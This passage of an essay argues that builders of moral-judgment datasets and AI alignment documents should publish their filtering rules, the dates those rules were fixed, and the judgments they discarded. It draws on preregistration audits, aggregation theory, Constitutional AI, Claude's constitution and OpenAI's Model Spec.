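Outsiders need to know a filter's rules to argue about it, so publishing them helps, but how much depends on the kind of circularity. Verdict circularity shrinks if the builder fixes the rules before seeing any verdicts and can prove it. Theory dependence and the regress of criteria remain, but outsiders can see the theory dependence, and they can see where the builder stopped the regress and object.

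### Fixing the rules before the verdicts arrive

Anyone who reads "we removed workers who accept white lies" can see that the remaining workers' disapproval of white lies is worthless as evidence. A builder who has to publish such a rule will probably drop it.

A builder who picks a neutral-sounding rule because of the verdict it produces is harder to catch. Suppose a builder believes an act is wrong, tries several reasonable filters, and publishes only one that gives the label "wrong". Each filter has an 80% chance of giving that label if the act is wrong and a 40% chance if it is permissible. A reader who starts with even odds should respond very differently depending on how many filters the builder tried.

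| Filters tried | Chance of finding one that says "wrong" if the act is wrong | The same chance if the act is permissible | Reader's confidence that the act is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 60% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 52% |

The published rule could be worded identically in every row. The table assumes that the filters succeed or fail independently. Real filters work on the same raw judgments and tend to agree, so the loss would be smaller but in the same direction. If the builder filed the rule with a third party before collecting any judgments, the reader can use the first row, provided the builder didn't also file other rules and leave them undisclosed.

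A registration date doesn't prove that the builder was unaware of the likely result. A builder who knows from a pilot study that people with a relative on the kidney waiting list tend to favor moving heavy drinkers down it could still choose a rule that keeps those people because of their verdict, and then register it. Registering every filter the builder plans to compare is also better than registering only one.

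### Moral premises after publication

Publishing the filter criteria helps readers when the premises behind the filter are disputed. A model's agreement with a moral view supports that view only for people who accept those premises, and readers can't tell whether they do until they know what the premises are. For example, a reader who learns that a builder excluded people with alcohol dependence in the family can decide whether that was sensible. If the builder also released the labels, the reader can put those people back and recount.

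Publishing the filter criteria does not change how much the premise affects the labels. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a broader version of this point about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Many alignment researchers respond to moral disagreement by collecting and combining many people's judgments. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only relocates the moral decisions, often opaquely, even though it seems to spare engineers from taking sides. Someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to record and weigh what people say, and which procedure to use to combine it.

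They use the example of a social media company that must decide whether to censor the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl" to show how much the method of combination can matter. Their simplified version has three considerations.

| Consideration | Censoring the photograph | Leaving it up |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | Favorable | Unfavorable |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | Favorable |
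| It is a historical document | Unfavorable | Favorable |

If the company counts favorable marks, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If an option needs at least two favorable marks to be permissible, leaving it up is the only permissible option. But if a single unfavorable mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The facts and everyone's views of them are the same under all three rules. The company is combining considerations, but Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's judgments raises similar problems. They cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting procedure can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions all at once.

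In the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, W. Russell Neuman makes a similar argument about correcting an unbalanced set of voices. A builder could weight people by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, or give every group the same total weight. Neuman thinks no choice is neutral and concludes that "Reweighting a model is itself an act of political philosophy."

In an invented example, 80 judges belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority. Forty-eight of the majority and five of the minority call an act permissible. If every judge counts equally, 53% call the act permissible, and the builder labels it "permissible". If each group counts equally, the builder averages 60% and 25%, gets 42.5%, and labels it "wrong". A builder who leaves the weights alone is still choosing to count every judge equally.

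Neuman is right, as are Baum and Slavkovik, that a builder can't find a setting free of moral assumptions. But some assumptions are much more widely shared than others, and a reader who knows which ones a builder made can tell how widely shared they are. Publishing the criteria also answers the complaint about opacity, which is a separate fault from having made a moral choice. Baum and Slavkovik think that, without agreement on moral principles, the best anyone can do is make the assumptions explicit and keep them open to scrutiny and revision. They don't want researchers to stop combining people's judgments.

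### Where the regress stops

Suppose a builder names the five experts who approved its filter and publishes their reasons. A critic can then point out that all five trained in the same philosophical tradition, which nobody could have said if the builder had written only "experts approved our criteria". But someone has to rule on the objection. If the experts do, they are judging their own competence, and if the builder sets up an appeals board, critics can ask who chose it.

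Releasing the raw judgments partly solves this problem. A critic can then apply different rules and publish a rival set of labels without having to persuade the panel. The regress continues, because readers need a criterion for choosing between the two sets, but the builder can no longer decide for everyone else where it stops.

Outsiders may also object to rules that seem too harmless to need a defense. Builders often treat all judges alike, which usually seems fair. Baum and Slavkovik call this condition anonymity and doubt that it always suits moral questions, since people's backgrounds and experience shape what they notice. They also discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, under which some matters are for particular individuals to decide, not the group. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block nude images, and letting the average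 user decide would violate that person's autonomy. A critic could make the same objection to a dataset and say that no pool of judges, however carefully chosen, should settle this question for other people.

### What a builder has to publish

A sentence such as "we removed low-quality responses" tells outsiders almost nothing. They need five things, each for a different purpose.

| What to publish | What outsiders can do with it |
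|---|---|
| Rules precise enough for two people to apply alike | Repeat the filtering |
| The date on which the builder fixed each rule | Check whether the builder had already seen the verdicts |
| The reason for each rule | Find the moral premise and dispute it |
| The dropped labels, with the rule that removed each one | Measure how far each rule moved the answer |
| A procedure for objections, with a record of past ones | Get a bad rule changed |

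A builder can test the precision of a rule by giving it to two people separately. Suppose each applies "no personal stake" to the same 100 judges and drops 20 of them, but only 12 are on both lists. They agree about 84 judges, which sounds good. But two people who each dropped 20 judges at random would agree about 68 on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

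kappa = (84 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.5

The two people's agreement is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect. Each keeps 80 judges, and 72 of them are the same. If the eight judges that only the first person keeps all say "yes", and the eight that only the second keeps all say "no", their reported shares of "yes" will differ by ten percentage points, even though both people followed the published rule.

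Even a numerical rule can be incomplete. For example, the four-out-of-five rule for ETHICS leaves open whether the four workers also had to agree with the scenario's writer.

AI researchers have proposed standard forms for much of this information. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for builders to answer about why they made a dataset, where the data came from, how they cleaned it and whether they kept the raw data. *CrowdWorkSheets*, by Mark Díaz and colleagues, focuses on the people who supply labels and covers how the builder chose them and handled their disagreements. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues have argued for annotator-level labels, which record each person's answer instead of only the majority's.

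A builder could fill in both forms and still leave outsiders unable to test the filter. The sentence "we excluded people with a personal stake" in a datasheet describes the rule but doesn't show how the excluded people voted. Annotator-level labels are more useful, as long as they include the people the builder dropped. If they cover only the people who passed, outsiders can study disagreement among them but can't undo the filter.

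Builders seldom keep the records such a test needs, as Fleisig and colleagues found when they looked for datasets for studying spam filters. Their requirements were narrow, so their search doesn't measure how often builders publish individual answers in general. But testing a filter for competent moral judges requires much the same records.

Builders also have good reasons to withhold some information. A worker's age, town and family history of alcoholism may be enough to identify them, and the worker may have answered only on a promise of privacy. The builder could release the answers without the personal details, marking each removed answer with a code for the rule that excluded it. Outsiders could then measure each rule's effect, but they couldn't check whether the builder had applied it to the right people. A trusted auditor could check that in private, though the public would then have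 to trust the auditor too.

### Whether researchers follow the rules they publish

Psychologists have much more experience than dataset builders with fixing exclusion rules in advance. When researchers preregister a study, they post a plan in a public repository before they see the data, ideally before they collect any. The plan can state which participants they will exclude.

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked whether researchers kept to these plans. They took all 23 articles, with 38 plans in total, that the journal *Psychological Science* had published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They had to set aside 11 of the plans. In four cases, readers couldn't identify or find the final plan, and the other seven plans lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

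That left 27 studies. Two followed their plans in every respect that Claesen and colleagues checked, and one more disclosed all its changes. The other 24 had at least one change that the researchers didn't fully disclose. Exclusion rules were among the weakest points. Ten studies kept to their rules, five changed them and said so, and 12 changed them without full disclosure. Twelve studies used at least one exclusion rule that wasn't in the plan, and eight failed to report at least one that was.

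One of the studies that did disclose its changes would be a good model for dataset builders. Its researchers had planned to exclude people who failed a check, and removed eight. They then found four more who clearly hadn't followed the instructions, and removed them too. They reported that these four exclusions were unplanned and that including the four people would not have changed any of the results.

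Later audits have covered other fields. Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024) examined gambling research in *Preregistration specificity and adherence*, and *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* applied the same approach as Claesen and colleagues. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson's team audited studies that measure the brain's electrical activity. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) and *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses* audited meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies and so need rules about which studies to include.

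| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claesen and colleagues | 27 psychology studies | 3 followed the plan or disclosed every change |
| Heirene and colleagues | 20 gambling papers | 13 had undeclared changes |
| *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* | Papers in autism journals | 4 (28%) followed the plan or disclosed every change |
| The Transmitter | 92 papers on brain activity | 15 followed the plan fully |
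| *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* | 100 meta-analyses | All departed from the plan, with a median of 9 changes |
| *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses* | 35 meta-analyses | 6 changed the rules on which studies to include |

The largest of these efforts, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), compared 300 preregistered studies with their plans and found a similar pattern. Undisclosed changes were frequent, and exclusion rules were one of the main places where plan and paper differed.

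These counts overstate the problem in one respect, because they include trivial changes. One team in Claesen and colleagues' sample had planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake. Clayson doesn't suspect fraud, and thinks busy researchers probably don't bother to report small changes that they expect to make no difference. But a builder who changes a filter after seeing the verdicts may also believe the change is small, and readers can't check whether it is if the builder doesn't report it.

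Researchers' departures from their plans would matter less if the plans still reduced bias. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others. If preregistration stops researchers from adjusting an analysis until it produces a striking result, the preregistered studies should have had fewer statistically significant results and smaller effects. The researchers found no clear difference in either. Preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537. The margin of error doesn't rule out some benefit, and people who preregister may differ from those who don't. Still, the study is poor support for the idea that announcing a rule is enough to stop people from bending it.

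Dataset builders could do better than this, because many of their rules are mechanical. A builder can publish a short program that takes the raw judgments, applies a quiz-score or agreement threshold, and produces the final labels. Anyone can run it, and if its labels don't match the published ones, the builder has departed from the published rule. This wouldn't work for a rule that needs human judgment, such as one that tells an auditor to remove workers who give poor reasons.

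### Authority that the rules haven't earned

A published procedure can make a dataset look more trustworthy than it is. The preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* showed that a plan existed, but the journal had not reviewed the plans, and a casual reader could easily have assumed that the researchers had followed them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, the journal has since withdrawn its badges and now examines preregistered studies more closely. Authors must say which parts of a study they preregistered and whether they departed from the plan. The editors, Simine Vazire and Tom Hardwicke, also encourage them to fill in a table of changes, and think that even a flawed plan with a clear table is often better than no plan.

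Moral datasets can also gain authority when researchers use them as answer keys. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two of them scored the models' verdicts against a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' judgments. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of the reference answer. Even if a dataset's builder states that the labels record the opinions of selected workers, few readers will check who those workers were once another team reports that a model got 88% "correct".

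A long, precise account of the filter could make researchers more likely to treat the labels as an answer key, because it resembles the protocol of a medical trial. Without an outcome to check, such as patients' recovery, a precise protocol shows only that the builder was careful. Keeping the rules secret wouldn't help, because researchers would treat the labels that way anyway. Builders could help more by stating next to the rules what the labels are evidence of, for instance "the majority view of 136 people who passed a quiz on kidney disease".

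In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) defend filtering as a source of legitimate authority. They compare referendums with a procedure, proposed earlier by Savulescu and colleagues, for laundering public attitudes and checking them against moral theories. Their example is whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their priority for health care. They argue that a referendum gives a crude answer and risks a tyranny of the majority. The procedure asks for people's reasons, lets opinions depend on circumstances, and screens out bias and prejudice. They conclude that it can give a policy stronger legitimacy than a vote can.

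The researchers have a good case against reducing a complicated question to yes or no. Their screening is harder to defend to the people whose judgments it removes. Someone who thinks heavy drinkers deserve lower priority may learn that researchers classed this view as a prejudice. A person who loses a referendum can at least see the count. Researchers could similarly publish how many judgments they removed, on what grounds, and what the result would have been with those judgments included. Without that information, the public has to take the researchers' word that the results are "bias-filtered", when people disagree about what counts as bias.

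### Rules that can change

The philosopher Matthew Brophy makes the most optimistic case for open criteria. His 2025 paper *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* discusses Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. AI-generated feedback based on those principles replaces much of the feedback from human raters. Brophy objected that the principles could be fixed or ad hoc, and that they often reflected whatever norms the developers had picked.

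Brophy wants developers to treat the principles as revisable, in the following cycle.

1. Developers draft principles from expert advice, public input and existing documents, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
2. They describe particular situations to a varied group of people and ask how an AI system ought to behave in each.
3. They compare the principles and the answers with moral theories, law, and research on bias and moral psychology.
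4. Where these conflict, they revise whichever part has the weakest support, and this may be a principle.

Brophy also suggests using software to score how well a model's judgments fit its principles and background theories. Persistent conflict would automatically trigger a human review of the constitution. He admits that turning a moral theory into a score can oversimplify it. The score would also depend on moral premises, because someone has to decide what counts as a conflict with, say, Rawls's idea of fairness.

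This cycle deals with the regress by giving no one final authority. Experts check the public's judgments, and those judgments can overturn the experts' principles. Brophy thinks a process like this gives the result some justification beyond what people think of the model's answers. Baum and Slavkovik also recommend openness to revision, but only as the best available option when people can't agree on principles. Their caution seems wiser, because a company could repeat all four steps every year with advisers who share its outlook and end up with principles that are very coherent but no better supported.

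Builders can keep a filter's rules open to revision and still fix them before seeing verdicts if they work in numbered versions. Suppose a builder fixes version 1 in January and applies it to judgments collected in February. In March, critics show that its rule about personal stakes removes nearly everyone who has experienced discrimination, and the builder narrows the rule. Version 2 may well be better, but the February judgments helped shape it, so they can't serve as an independent test of it. That test requires judgments collected after version 2 was fixed, which most builders will find expensive to get. The builder can still use the February judgments for training, as long as they aren't presented as fresh evidence.

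### Claude's constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long statements of how they want their models to behave, and revised them in 2026. On January 21, Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes it as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, note that the constitution is 84 pages long, names Claude as its main reader, and discusses the reasons behind the values.

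Giving reasons makes it easier for outsiders to find and dispute a premise, but it may also make the document harder to apply consistently. Two people will usually agree on whether an answer breaks a short, flat prohibition, but may disagree about which of two answers better respects a long discussion of honesty and kindness. A builder who used such a document to filter training examples would need to measure that disagreement.

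OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a public framework for model behavior. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) say that the Model Spec changes as OpenAI collects feedback and finds new cases, and they introduce tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. A high score on these tests means that a model behaves as OpenAI intended, but it isn't evidence that the intentions are right, just as Delphi's match with its own labels wasn't evidence that the labels were right.

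According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18 update clarified how models should interact with teenagers and handle false premises, removed outdated guidance for older models, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. None of the listed changes concerns the choice of human raters. The notes also don't link any change to a particular objection, so a critic who had complained about the old wording couldn't tell from them whether the complaint had made a difference.

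*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives some information about whose judgment went into it. It names the lead authors and several other contributors, but it thanks external reviewers without naming them or explaining how Anthropic chose them. The list of authors also includes "several Claude models". Anthropic had already trained those models toward its own standards, so their approval of the new document would not be independent support for it.

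Both documents describe the behavior a company is aiming for, but they don't record how it selected human judgments along the way. Anthropic writes that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves, but readers can't tell from it how many people rated Claude's answers, what instructions they followed, or how many ratings failed a quality check. If raters who approved of an answer were twice as likely to fail that check as raters who objected to it, the constitution would read the same. Outsiders would need the pass rates or the discarded ratings to detect that difference.
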